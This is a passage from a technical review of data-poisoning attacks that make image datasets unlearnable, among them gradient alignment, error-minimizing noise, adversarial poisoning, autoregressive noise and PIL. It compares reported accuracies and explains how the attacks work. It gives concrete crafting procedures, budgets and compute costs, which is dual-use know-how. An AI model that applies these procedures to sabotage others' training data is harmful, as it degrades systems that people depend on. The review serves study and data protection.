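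Two gaps remain unexplained. The figures of 36.83% and 44.82% come from the same training code, budget and stated crafting settings, yet they differ by 8 points, about four times the standard error of the first. The figures of 46.66% and 55.34% differ by almost 9 points, about eleven times the standard error of the second. Fowl and colleagues do not name the victim model in the small-sample tests. If it was not a ResNet-18, that could explain some of the second gap, but not the first.

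A likely cause is that the team crafted a new set of perturbations for each test, perhaps with fewer restarts in some, and some sets are stronger than others. The standard errors would not include this variation if they come from training several victims on a single set.

The paper gives the same clean baseline, 93.16% with a standard error of 0.08, for both the team's code and the outside code. Two separate measurements are unlikely to match so exactly, so the team probably used one number twice. This should introduce only a small error, because a ResNet-18 trained for longer with the adapted outside code reached 94.56%.

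When the victim's model is unknown, an accuracy in the low or mid 50s is more realistic than 36.83%. Because of the unexplained gaps, a difference of less than about 9 points between two of the paper's tests is also weak evidence of a real effect, and several of the differences below are that small.

### Crafting from a small sample

The standard procedure uses the whole clean dataset both to train the surrogate and to compute the target gradient. A company that has just started collecting pictures may not have enough for either step. Fowl and colleagues tested the two steps separately.

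They first estimated the target gradient from a random 10% of the images and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. An estimate that points in nearly the same direction as the full gradient should give similar perturbations. At a perturbation bound of 8/255, the five architectures reached accuracies between 49.14% and 62.44%, somewhat higher than with the full gradient.

At the other budgets, the attack with the estimated target was 5 to 8 points weaker against all five networks at 4/255, but 2 to 15 points stronger against all five at 16/255. These results are harder to understand, because nothing in the method suggests that a rougher target should help when the budget is larger. Fowl and colleagues report them without standard errors, so the results may again reflect differences between sets of perturbations.

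In the second test, the surrogate also trained on the small sample. With 10% of the data, or 5,000 images, it trained for ten times as many epochs to keep the number of training steps about the same. This surrogate was less accurate than one trained on all the data, but its perturbations worked about as well. The victim's accuracy was 44.09%, compared with 46.66% when the full dataset was used.

With 5% of the data, or 2,500 images, the victim reached 74.64% accuracy, so the attack lost more than half its effect. The attack therefore seems to need between 250 and 500 clean images per class on CIFAR-10. If the total grows in proportion to the number of classes, the attack would need several hundred thousand clean photographs for a dataset like ImageNet.

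### Perturbing one image at a time

Fowl and colleagues treat the length of the crafting gradient, which is in the denominator of the cosine, as a constant when they differentiate, so that they can perturb images one at a time. Programmers call this detaching the denominator.

The full derivative shows what this leaves out. Let t be the target gradient scaled to length one and g the crafting gradient. For any one pixel value δ,

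```
d(cosine)/dδ   =   [ d(t · g)/dδ   −   cosine × d‖g‖/dδ ]  /  ‖g‖
```

Detaching the denominator removes the second term in the brackets. Because the updates use only the derivative's sign, the missing term matters only if it would reverse that sign. Suppose that raising a pixel's value increases t · g at a rate of 0.5 and the length of g at a rate of 0.8. If the cosine is 0.3, the brackets contain 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26, and the pixel moves the same way with or without the second term. If the cosine is 0.9, they contain 0.5 − 0.72 = −0.22, and removing the second term reverses the pixel's direction.

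Fowl and colleagues' proof requires that changing a pixel affect the dot product more than the length. This condition is sufficient because the cosine is never greater than 1, but it has to hold for every image and throughout the permitted range. One step of the printed proof omits a factor, the length of the target gradient. The argument works if the target gradient is first scaled to length one, as in the formula above.

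The experiments compare joint crafting with independent crafting, where each image gets its perturbation separately.

| Share of the data used for surrogate and target | Crafted jointly | Crafted independently |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46.66% | Not reported |
| 10% | 44.09% | 36.42% |
| 5% | 74.64% | 59.59% |

Independent crafting did more damage in both comparisons. If the condition in the proof held for every pixel, the two methods would produce identical perturbations from the same starting point, and the results would differ only by chance. The 8-point difference with 10% of the data could be chance, since it is about as large as the unexplained gaps between the paper's baselines. The 15-point difference with 5% of the data is less likely to be chance, and suggests that the condition often fails in practice.

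This failure helps the poisoner, possibly because independent crafting in effect maximizes a dot product instead of a cosine. Like DeepConfuse, it then favours perturbations that produce large training gradients, which move the victim's weights further at each step. Fowl and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Independent crafting would also let users perturb their own pictures before uploading them. Each device would need the surrogate's weights and the target gradient, which has one entry per weight. For a ResNet-18, the weights and the gradient are about 44 megabytes each.

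### Face recognition

Face-recognition systems have to identify people who were not in their training data. Developers usually train a network to tell thousands of other people apart and then remove its last layer. The remaining network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face. The system identifies the person in a new photograph by finding the reference photographs with the most similar embeddings.

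Fowl and colleagues assume that the poisoner can perturb the training photographs but not the reference photographs. This makes the task harder, because the poisoner has to make the network worse at describing faces in general.

They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 8,806 people for training and 1,000 others for testing. The surrogate and victim were both ResNet-18 networks trained for 125 epochs. They crafted the perturbations with 50 steps and one random start, compared with 240 steps and eight starts on CIFAR-10. They also tested verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, where guessing would be right about half the time. They did this on four other collections, and the table includes two of them, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and AgeDB.

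| Budget | Identification, CelebA | Verification, LFW | Verification, AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.02% | 97.93% | 85.40% |
| 8/255 | 85.54% | 95.20% | 76.88% |
| 16/255 | 61.53% | 76.03% | 59.45% |
| 32/255 | 39.77% | 70.55% | 59.87% |

At 8/255, identification accuracy fell by only 5.5 points. Fowl and colleagues argue that even a few points can preserve a company's competitive advantage. That may be true, but it hardly helps a person who doesn't want to be recognised if the system is right 86% of the time instead of 91%. The attack did serious damage only at 16/255, where the changes are easier to see.

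The figures here come from the paper's table, which doesn't match its text. The text says that identification accuracy at 16/255 dropped by 36% to 61%, but the table shows a drop of 29.5 points, or 32% in relative terms. The text also says that verification accuracy fell by as much as 35%, but the largest fall in the table is 27.4 points. Fowl and colleagues repeated both the wording and the table in the workshop version.

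Fowl and colleagues conclude that a poisoner can strengthen the attack by using a larger surrogate. When they crafted the perturbations on a ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family, the ResNet-18 victim's identification accuracy at 8/255 fell to 79.53%. The accuracy loss roughly doubled, and AgeDB verification fell to 63.78%.

That conclusion is based on one pair of networks and one kind of image. In the team's later paper, which used ordinary adversarial examples as poison on CIFAR-10, perturbations from a ResNet-50 did less damage to all five architectures than those from a ResNet-18. So the best surrogate may depend on the attack and the dataset.

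### Making the noise less visible

The perturbation budget limits how much each pixel value can change, but not how the noise looks overall. Fowl and colleagues tried to make the noise less noticeable by adding a penalty to the alignment loss, which trades some alignment for a better-looking image. All of these tests used a budget of 8/255 and the team's own training code.

| Penalty | What it discourages | Victim's accuracy |
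|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.82% |
| SSIM | Loss of structural similarity to the original image | 51.09% |
| Total variation | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 53.39% |
| ℓ2 | Large total change, measured by the squares of the pixel changes | 69.8% |

The ℓ2 penalty weakened the attack by far the most, by 25 points. It pushes the poisoner to use less of the budget, so it should work much like a smaller budget. In the black-box test, a ResNet-18 trained on images perturbed by at most 4/255 reached a similar accuracy, 68.15%.

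The other two penalties weaken the attack by 6 and 9 points, which is within the paper's unexplained variation. They may offer a better trade-off between visibility and attack strength, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Fowl and colleagues show one example image for each penalty and do not measure how visible the noise is, for instance by asking people to spot the altered picture. A weaker ℓ2 penalty might have given an equally good-looking image while weakening the attack less.

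### What the poisoner still needs

The attack needs no information about the victim's network, but it does need clean, labelled images and a surrogate trained to classify them. For ImageNet, the team could download the surrogate. An owner of more specialised images, such as medical scans, would probably have to train one. In the later paper, Fowl and colleagues list the large amount of clean data needed to estimate the target gradient as a limitation, even though 10% of CIFAR-10 had been enough.

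Computing time is another drawback. On four GPUs, training the CIFAR-10 surrogate took 12.5 minutes and crafting took 140 minutes per restart. With the standard eight restarts, the whole process takes almost 19 hours, or about 3 GPU-days. That is around half of the 5 to 7 GPU-days that the same team estimated for DeepConfuse. A single restart would reduce the total to about 10 GPU-hours, but the perturbations might be weaker.

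On ImageNet, each group of 25,000 images took almost 17 hours. If that time includes all the restarts, the whole dataset takes about 140 GPU-days. This is a lot of compute, but a small fraction of the thousands of GPU-days that DeepConfuse might need for the same dataset, and the groups can run in parallel.

Yu and Sakuma (2024), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, point out that some later attacks need no surrogate, such as one that makes its perturbations with randomly generated filters. Yu and Sakuma's own attack still needs a surrogate, though it assumes no knowledge of the victim's architecture, initial weights or training. It also needs additional clean images from the same source as the original dataset, and an owner who cannot obtain any has to set aside part of that dataset.

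## Do simpler perturbations do more damage?

Simpler perturbations mostly do more damage on CIFAR-10. Two attacks from 2021 optimize only a surrogate's loss on the perturbed images, instead of the poisoner's real goal, a high loss on clean images. One lowers the surrogate's loss and the other raises it. Both did more damage to a ResNet-18 than DeepConfuse or gradient alignment in the same test. Later attacks do about as well with a linear classifier as the surrogate, or with no surrogate.

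### Error-minimizing noise

A network learns little from an image whose loss is already close to zero. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) therefore look for perturbations that make each training image as easy as possible to fit. (A different Huang team used reverse cross-entropy.) Li and colleagues, in their survey, trace the idea of unlearnable data to this technique, although TensorClog and DeepConfuse had the same protective aim two years earlier.

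The objective contains two minimisations of the same loss:

```
minimise over θ:   Σᵢ  [ minimum over δᵢ in S  of  L( F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) ]
```

In the original bilevel problem, the poisoner and the victim want opposite things. Here the network and the perturbations work together, and the loss on clean images doesn't appear. For CIFAR-10, with a separate perturbation for each image, the procedure is:

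```
 1  start with a surrogate network θ and perturbations δ
 2  repeat:
 3      train θ for 10 steps on the perturbed images
 4      for every image, take 20 PGD steps on δᵢ that lower the loss at θ
 5  until θ misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images
```

PGD creates adversarial examples by raising the loss, and line 4 uses the same method to lower it. Huang and colleagues write that the network must train for only a few steps at a time. This is probably because a well-trained network would already fit the images, leaving PGD almost no loss to lower.

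The surrogate trains very little. Each round makes 20 passes over the data to update the noise but trains the surrogate on only ten batches. Huang and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes about 60% as much computation as a normal training run. Their normal run is 60 epochs, so this equals about 36 passes, or roughly two rounds.

With a budget of 8/255, the noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.77% to 19.93%. A ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 ended up within about a point of 19.93%, and a VGG-11 ended up at 29.00%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, a ResNet-18 fell from 60.42% to 12.20%.

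Huang and colleagues also made a version with one pattern per class, added to every image of that class. Making the patterns takes about 10% of a training run and needs only a fifth of the images, and the patterns lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 16.42%. They also computed patterns on shrunken ImageNet photographs, matched the classes by eye (zebras for horses, oxen for deer), and added the patterns to CIFAR-10. Three different networks trained on the altered images reached around 10% accuracy.

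However, shared patterns are easier to find. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, point out that averaging all the images in a class reveals the pattern, so a victim should be able to remove it. The class-wise results are also weaker evidence for the method, because random noise has a similar effect when every image in a class gets the same noise. In Huang and colleagues' test, such noise stopped a network from learning anything useful after about the 15th epoch, though a victim could avoid the damage by stopping training earlier.

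### Adversarial examples as training data

Fowl and colleagues published the second attack in June 2021, three months after gradient alignment. They call it adversarial poisoning. The poisoner trains one network on the clean images, freezes its weights θ*, turns every training image into an adversarial example for that network, and releases the results with their original labels. There are two versions:

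```
untargeted:         maximise over δ in S:   Σᵢ L( F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ )

class-targeted:     minimise over δ in S:   Σᵢ L( F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), g(yᵢ) )
```

The untargeted version pushes each image away from its correct class, towards whichever wrong class the gradient leads to. In the class-targeted version, g assigns every class a different class as its target. On CIFAR-10, g moves each label three places down the class list, so the frozen network classifies all perturbed cats as frogs and all perturbed frogs as trucks.

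Neither formula depends on the victim's training. The attack takes 250 PGD steps per image, and each step needs only the derivative of an ordinary loss with respect to the pixels, whereas gradient alignment has to differentiate a gradient. A typical CIFAR-10 run took about one GPU-day (6 hours on four GPUs), compared with about three GPU-days for gradient alignment. With a downloaded network and a single random start, the attack takes about an eighth as long. It perturbs each image independently, so a site can perturb each upload as it arrives. The main requirement is a network trained on clean data.

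With a budget of 8/255, the untargeted version reduced the accuracy of five common architectures to between 6.11% and 10.98%, and the targeted version reduced it to between 6.22% and 7.25%. Most of these results are below the 10% expected from guessing. At 4/255, the targeted version still reduced all five to between 20.53% and 28.49%. Gradient alignment had left the same architectures with more than 31% accuracy at four times that budget (16/255), although those models were trained for half as long.

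### The comparison of June 2021

Fowl and colleagues compared six kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10, all with a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-18 as the victim.

| Perturbation | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| TensorClog | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67% |
| DeepConfuse | 31.10% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 19.85% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 6.25% |

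DeepConfuse, the oldest attack here apart from TensorClog, left the victim's accuracy 22.6 points lower than gradient alignment did. Gradient alignment's advance was therefore in compute and access.

That conclusion depends on the DeepConfuse figure, and Fowl and colleagues do not explain how they obtained it. They may have trained the generator themselves or used somebody else's perturbed images. But they did not copy the original result, and the team behind GUE later found DeepConfuse even more damaging to a ResNet-18. Both teams' accuracies for DeepConfuse are below 36.83%, the lowest that Fowl and colleagues reported for gradient alignment on this network and budget. They also had no reason to neglect gradient alignment, which was their own method, so DeepConfuse's ranking as the more damaging attack looks secure.

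The figure for error-minimizing noise almost matches the 19.93% that Huang and colleagues measured. The figure for adversarial poisoning somewhat overstates the untargeted attack's typical strength, because that attack depends heavily on its random starting point and Fowl and colleagues say in their appendix that they report one of their better sets of perturbations. Adversarial poisoning would still rank first with the targeted attack, which is more stable and reached 7.25% on the same network.

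Fowl and colleagues also compared the two new attacks on face recognition, perturbing only the photographs of 50 people in a collection of more than 10,000. The network recognised those people 86% of the time without perturbations, 16% with error-minimizing noise and 8% with class-targeted poisoning. The comparison was unequal, though, because Huang and colleagues had computed their noise from photographs of 100 celebrities in another collection, while Fowl and colleagues used a network already trained on the collection under attack.

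### Why ImageNet needs class targets

The untargeted and targeted attacks do about equally well on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, but their results differ much more on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 trained on clean ImageNet images reached 66.56% accuracy.

| Budget | Untargeted | Class-targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 45.07% | 3.57% |
| 8/255 | 36.63% | 1.45% |

The targeted attack did far more damage at half the budget than the untargeted attack did at full budget. In a 40-epoch test of the targeted attack, the victim model reached 1.57% accuracy. The untargeted attack was no better than gradient alignment, which left a ResNet-18 with 37.58% accuracy after 40 epochs.

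Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted perturbations push the images into a small number of classes. The same added features then appear in images with many different labels, so they barely predict the label and the victim doesn't learn to use them. For example, if the attack pushes all 1,000 classes towards only ten, each kind of added feature appears under about 100 labels, and a network relying on that feature would pick the right label only about 1 time in 100. With class targets, each added feature belongs to exactly one label. If only hens receive ostrich features, those features predict the hen label perfectly, and the victim learns to classify ostriches as hens.

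This is still a hypothesis, but the CIFAR-10 results fit it. With only ten classes, an untargeted attack can easily spread over most of them, and Fowl and colleagues' prediction map for one such attack is well spread. They attribute the untargeted attack's instability to the same cause, since the random start influences which wrong class each image moves towards.

### Twenty steps or 250

Huang and colleagues had also tried adversarial noise, five months before Fowl and colleagues, and rejected it. They made an adversarial example of each CIFAR-10 training image with 20 PGD steps on a trained ResNet-18. A new network trained on these images still did well on clean ones. One adversarial pattern per class worked better, but accuracy still reached 50% during training. They concluded that when every image has its own perturbation, only error-minimizing noise makes data unlearnable.

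Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, attribute the disagreement to the number of steps. Fowl and colleagues did vary this number, with a ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim:

| PGD steps | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 16.53% |
| 100 | 9.87% |
| 250 | 6.25% |

More steps clearly make the attack stronger. But 50 steps already do more damage than error-minimizing noise, so the number of steps can explain the whole disagreement only if the attack goes from nearly harmless at 20 steps to severely damaging at 50. Fowl and colleagues did not test 20 steps, but they did test the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step and left the victim with 76.35% accuracy. If the damage grows steadily with the number of steps, 20 steps should leave accuracy somewhere between 76% and 17%, a much stronger effect than Huang and colleagues saw.

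Augmentation during crafting explains almost none of the gap. When Fowl and colleagues crafted the perturbations with signed Adam instead of plain PGD, the victim's accuracy was 6.17% with this augmentation and 6.96% without it.

The random start is a more likely explanation for the rest. Huang and colleagues used the untargeted attack, and if their perturbations pushed most images towards a few classes, it would have failed for the same reason as on ImageNet. The surrogates and the victims' training routines also differed. Without a 20-step test in Fowl and colleagues' set-up, we can't say how much each difference contributed.

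Later tests have supported the 250-step result, though they found a weaker effect. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a group that shares several members with Fowl's team, measured 16.84% with a different kind of perturbation budget. Liu, Chen and Zhang, who are independent of Fowl's team, measured 19.11% for the class-targeted version.

Some adversarial attacks make poor poisons. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, a standard choice for fooling trained networks, the ResNet-18 victim still reached 48.40% accuracy. The surrogate also matters, since the victim reached 81.79% when Fowl and colleagues used a surrogate adversarially trained to resist small perturbations.

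### Keeping the outer goal with neural tangent kernels

Yuan and Wu went the other way in 2021 and kept the poisoner's real goal. Their neural tangent generalization attack replaces the simulated training run with a formula. If the layers of a network are extremely wide, each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves like a linear function of its weights. For training with squared error, there is then an explicit expression for the network's average prediction after t steps:

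```
predictions on clean images   =   K_cp · K_pp⁻¹ · ( I − exp(−η t K_pp) ) · Y
```

Y contains the training labels, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. K_pp has one entry for each pair of poisoned training images, and K_cp has one for each pair of a clean and a poisoned image. Each entry is a value of the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on the other. The perturbations affect the predictions only through these two matrices, so the poisoner can differentiate the clean loss with respect to the pixels without unrolling the training steps.

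For all of CIFAR-10, K_pp would have 2.5 billion entries. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues object that the attack is slow and does not scale easily to large datasets. It also does less damage than the simpler attacks. A ResNet-18 that Liu and colleagues trained on Yuan and Wu's released perturbed images reached 30.22% accuracy. The formula describes networks far wider than a ResNet-18, which may be why a more faithful version of the poisoner's problem did not give a stronger attack.

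### Noise from a simple rule

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues generate perturbations without using a surrogate or looking at the images. They use an autoregressive process, a rule that computes each new value from the previous ones. Suppose each value is the average of the two before it. Starting from 4 and 2, the sequence continues 3, 2.5, 2.75. Starting from −6 and 2, it continues −2, 0, −1. In both sequences, half of one value plus half of the next, minus the one after, is always zero, even though the sequences look unrelated. For a sequence from another rule, such as 4, 2, 1, the same calculation gives 2.

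For images, the rule computes one value in a 3 by 3 pixel window from the other eight. The poisoner fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, slides the window across the image to compute the rest, crops off the random edge and scales the result to fit the budget. Each class has its own three rules, one for each colour. Two images of frogs get different noise because their random numbers differ, but both follow the same rules.

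A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, so it can carry out the zero test directly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a three-layer network and set all its weights by hand, using each class's eight coefficients and a −1 as the filters. It classified the noise perfectly without any training.

Finding ten sets of rules that differ enough from each other took about 11 hours on one ordinary processor, but the search is needed only once. The same ten sets lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.75% on CIFAR-10, 6.77% on photographs of house numbers and 11.65% on STL-10, which has larger pictures of everyday objects and animals. An owner with ten classes of images could use the same sets without training a network or collecting any clean data.

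These results use an ℓ2 budget of 1 on the two datasets of small images, and 3 on STL-10. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A budget of 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would change each value by 4.6 brightness levels. Some values can change more if others change less. With the usual limit of 8/255 on every value, the victim reached 20.49%, about the same as with error-minimizing noise.

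Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also gave the two older attacks an ℓ2 budget of 1. A ResNet-18 reached 16.84% accuracy with adversarial poisoning and 26.94% with error-minimizing noise. (One of their tables swaps these two figures, but two others give them as they are here.) When they halved the budget, autoregressive noise lost very little of its effect. The ResNet-18 reached 14.28% with it, compared with 25.04% with adversarial poisoning and 48.07% with error-minimizing noise. The difference was also large on a vision transformer, which is not built around convolutions. It reached 19.66% with autoregressive noise and about 41% with each of the others.

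### A linear classifier as the surrogate

Liu, Chen and Zhang, who are not the team behind GUE, keep a surrogate but make it as simple as possible. Their attack, Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), uses a linear classifier f, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight for each class and adds up the results. Such a classifier reaches only about 40% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The poisoner trains it on the clean data and then takes 30 PGD steps on

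```
minimise over δ:    0.9 × L( f(δ), y )   +   0.1 × KL( f(x − δ), uniform )

released image:     x − δ
```

The first term makes the classifier predict the correct class from δ alone. The second term pushes it towards equal probabilities for all classes when given the released image. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Subtracting a pattern δ that stands for the correct class can cancel the picture's own evidence for that class. The classifier is linear, so its scores for the released image are f(x) minus f(δ), and if the picture and δ both contain evidence for "frog", the subtraction lowers the frog score. The released images still contain a consistent pattern for each class, with the sign reversed, and a new network can learn to associate that pattern with the label.

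The first term causes nearly all of the drop in accuracy. The victim's accuracy was 13.12% with only the first term and 90.71% with only the second. Liu and colleagues keep the second term because it makes the results more consistent when the victim uses different augmentations.

Crafting perturbations for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds on one GPU. They lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%, and that of four other architectures to between 14.05% and 20.32%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, all five networks reached only 1.36% to 3.14%. Perturbations from a surrogate that can barely classify the images can therefore damage networks that would otherwise classify them well.

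### Nine attacks in one test

The same paper has the most useful recent comparison. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 poisoned by each of nine attacks in turn, using random crops and flips, and timed most of the attacks. Training on clean data gave 91.45% accuracy.

| Attack | Surrogate | Crafting time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ensemble protection | Several saved stages of one training run | 7.4 hours | 8.94% |
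| PIL | Linear classifier | 41 seconds | 12.87% |
| Autoregressive noise | None | 4.2 hours | 17.57% |
| Adversarial poisoning, class-targeted | One trained network | 11.2 hours | 19.11% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | Adversarially trained network | 15.1 hours | 23.24% |
| Synthetic noise | None | 2.5 seconds | 23.92% |
| Error-minimizing noise | Network trained along with the noise | 28 minutes | 24.82% |
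| Neural tangent attack | Formula for very wide networks | Not reported | 30.22% |
| Random filters, limited to 8/255 | None | 9 seconds | 87.45% |

Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise consists of random patterns drawn separately for each class. The synthetic and autoregressive noises have an ℓ2 budget of 1, and the others have the usual budget of 8/255. The time for autoregressive noise may include the search for its rules.

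Crafting time has almost no relation to damage. Three attacks that took 2.5 seconds, 28 minutes and 15 hours to craft left the victim with nearly the same accuracy. PIL was about 1,000 times faster than adversarial poisoning and did somewhat more damage. The random filters were also fast. Their original version left the victim with 24.74% accuracy, but it changes the average pixel value by about 22 brightness levels, and the effect almost disappeared under the usual perturbation limit.

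Simpler perturbations do not always do more damage, however. Self-ensemble protection, which did the most damage, extends adversarial poisoning by crafting the perturbations on the surrogate's weights from several stages of training. Its advantage over adversarial poisoning supports the suspicion that a single set of weights is not enough, though the two attacks may differ in other ways.

The team that invented PIL ran the comparison, using the original code for most of the rival attacks. But the results depend on the training routine. Adversarial poisoning scored 19.11% here and 7.25% in Fowl and colleagues' own test. When Liu and colleagues turned off the crops and flips, it was weaker still, at 35.90%, and fell behind error-minimizing noise, at 21.43%. Gaps of a few points in the table therefore do not establish which attack is stronger.

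Researchers also disagree about how low a poisoned network's accuracy should be. Liu and colleagues prefer accuracy close to chance (10%), because a network that scores well below chance has learned something about the images. Fowl and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues before them, wanted accuracy to be as low as possible.

The 2026 comparison includes neither DeepConfuse nor gradient alignment. Judging by their results on a ResNet-18 elsewhere, DeepConfuse would fall between synthetic noise and the neural tangent attack, or slightly outside that range, and gradient alignment would fall well below both.

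## Why does a network that fits the poisoned images fail on clean ones?

A poisoned network may fail on clean images because it has learned to rely on the perturbations, which clean images lack. It may also fail because the perturbations have led it to associate real features with the wrong labels. There is good evidence for both explanations, but for different attacks. Error-minimizing noise seems to work mainly in the first way, and adversarial poisoning mainly in the second. DeepConfuse shows signs of both. None of the main experiments includes gradient alignment.

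### Noise that gives away the label

Neural networks often rely on any feature of the training images that predicts the label. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a network may learn to look for grass and then miss a cow on a beach. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. A perturbation that people cannot see can also be a shortcut if it differs consistently from class to class.

The noise-only test by Feng and colleagues, mentioned earlier for CIFAR-10, shows that DeepConfuse creates such shortcuts on all three of their datasets.

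| Dataset | Chance | Correct from training-image noise | Correct from test-image noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 95.62% | 95.15% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 50% | 88.87% | 93.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 78.57% | 72.98% |

On CIFAR-10, a classifier of this kind was about 29% accurate on clean test images, but 73% accurate when given only the noise generated for those images. Since the generator never receives labels, it must have learned to distinguish the classes itself and to give each one its own kind of noise.

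Feng and colleagues conclude that the classifier overfits to the noise, which then accounts for most of the drop in training loss. The cross-entropy loss helps explain why the classifier does not also learn from the picture. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct class's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to that class. Once the noise has raised p to 0.99, that magnitude is only 0.01, so the picture has little further influence on the weights.

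Yu and colleagues tested whether the perturbations from other attacks also reveal the label. They gave each CIFAR-10 perturbation the label of its image, discarded the image, and trained two simple models on the perturbations: a linear classifier and a network with a single hidden layer of 30 units. A set of patterns is called linearly separable if a linear classifier can sort it perfectly.

| Training data | Linear classifier | Small network |
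|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepConfuse noise | 100% | 100% |
| Neural tangent noise | 100% | 100% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial noise, untargeted | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial noise, class-targeted | 100% | 100% |

These accuracies are measured on the training patterns, and a linear classifier with 30,720 weights can fit some of 50,000 patterns by chance. But it cannot fit everything, since it did not fit the clean images. Yu and colleagues also checked whether the result came from the surrogate networks, which use ReLU activations and are therefore piecewise linear. When they made new error-minimizing and adversarial noise with a smooth activation function, the linear classifier still fitted at least 92.7% of it.

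To test whether separability itself causes the failure or is only a side effect of the real cause, Yu and colleagues made noise that had no other useful property. They drew random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, with one corner for each class, turned each coordinate into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and scaled the result down. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise reached 13.54% accuracy, compared with 94.69% when trained on clean data. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100, and from 79.7% to 11.0% on 100 classes of ImageNet. The noise was made without using any images, so it cannot contain features of frogs or trucks, which shows that a shortcut alone is enough to make a network fail on clean images.

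Yu and colleagues call linear separability a sufficient condition for a successful attack, but their own experiments contradict this. When they used the same separable construction without the patches, giving every pixel its own coordinate, the victim's accuracy stayed high under ordinary random crops and flips. A useful shortcut must also survive augmentation, which the patches probably do because shifting an image by a few pixels leaves most of each patch in place.

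### Features of the wrong class

Fowl and colleagues argue that adversarial poisoning works by adding features of the wrong class to images. Their ImageNet attack, for example, adds ostrich features to images of hens. They draw on earlier research, which found that a small perturbation can change some of the features that are useful for classifying images. A network trained on cat images with added frog features learns to classify clean images of frogs as cats.

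A ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data classified 99.99% of its perturbed training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the clean originals of those same images. Removing the perturbation from a training image is enough to cause the failure, so it has little to do with unfamiliar pictures. Not every mismatch between training and test images causes this failure, because networks trained with random noise of the same size still do well on clean images.

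If Fowl and colleagues are right, the victim's mistakes should mirror the surrogate's. They tested this with class-targeted poisons and found that the victim confused the same pairs of classes in reverse. For example, if the poison makes the surrogate classify cats as frogs, the victim tends to classify clean frogs as cats. A network that had learned only to infer labels from the noise would not be expected to make these particular errors.

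Victims were also trained on the same poisoned images with each label replaced by the class that the surrogate predicted. For example, a perturbed cat that the surrogate classified as a frog was labeled "frog". Clean test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 78.98%, or to 75.69% when the label was the surrogate's full list of probabilities instead of a single class. The perturbations must contain a lot of real information about the classes, because most of the new labels do not match what a person sees in the picture.

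The new network might also recover accuracy by copying the surrogate's class boundaries, which it could learn from the surrogate's labels whatever the images show. To test this, Fowl and colleagues had the surrogate label photographs of house numbers as if they were CIFAR-10 images, then trained a network on those photographs and labels. It reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is well above chance, so copied boundaries could explain some of the recovery, but not most of it.

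Another experiment shows that the victim network also learns from the original image beneath the perturbation. Fowl and colleagues relabelled a class-targeted dataset and removed every picture of a cat. With their three-place shift, the only images still labelled "cat" were airplanes with cat features added. A network trained on this set could still recognise clean cats, because it had learned those added features. It could not recognise clean frogs and tended to call them trucks, because it had also learned from the visible frogs in images perturbed towards "truck" and labelled as trucks.

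### One perturbation can do both

A perturbation can reveal the label and carry misleading features at the same time, as in the logistic regression example used earlier to explain gradient alignment. Each clean image there had one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, and the poisoner added −0.03 times the label to every feature. A linear classifier could therefore read the label from the noise at any single position.

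The victim's score on a poisoned image is the sum of its scores on the picture and on the noise:

```
clean picture:     0.97 × 1        −  10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02   =   −1.03
noise alone:      −0.97 × 0.03     +  10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03   =    2.97
poisoned image:                                                   1.94
```

A positive score means a correct answer. This victim would get every answer right in Feng and colleagues' noise-only test, and its noise would pass Yu and colleagues' separability test. Yet it still uses the weak features of the picture, with the wrong sign, and so gets every clean image wrong.

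Both tests can show that a shortcut exists, but they cannot rule out wrong-class features. The victim's accuracy on clean images is more informative, because accuracy well below chance requires systematic errors, which wrong-class features would produce and a shortcut alone would not. In Fowl and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored below chance on clean images after training on adversarial poisons, but above chance after training on images with error-minimizing or synthetic noise.

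### Shortcuts that a linear classifier cannot read

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) repeated the separability test with more attacks. A linear classifier fitted almost all of the noise from every attack except the autoregressive one, where it reached only 39.58% accuracy, compared with 53.88% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with autoregressive noise scored only 13.77% on clean images, so an attack can succeed without linearly separable noise.

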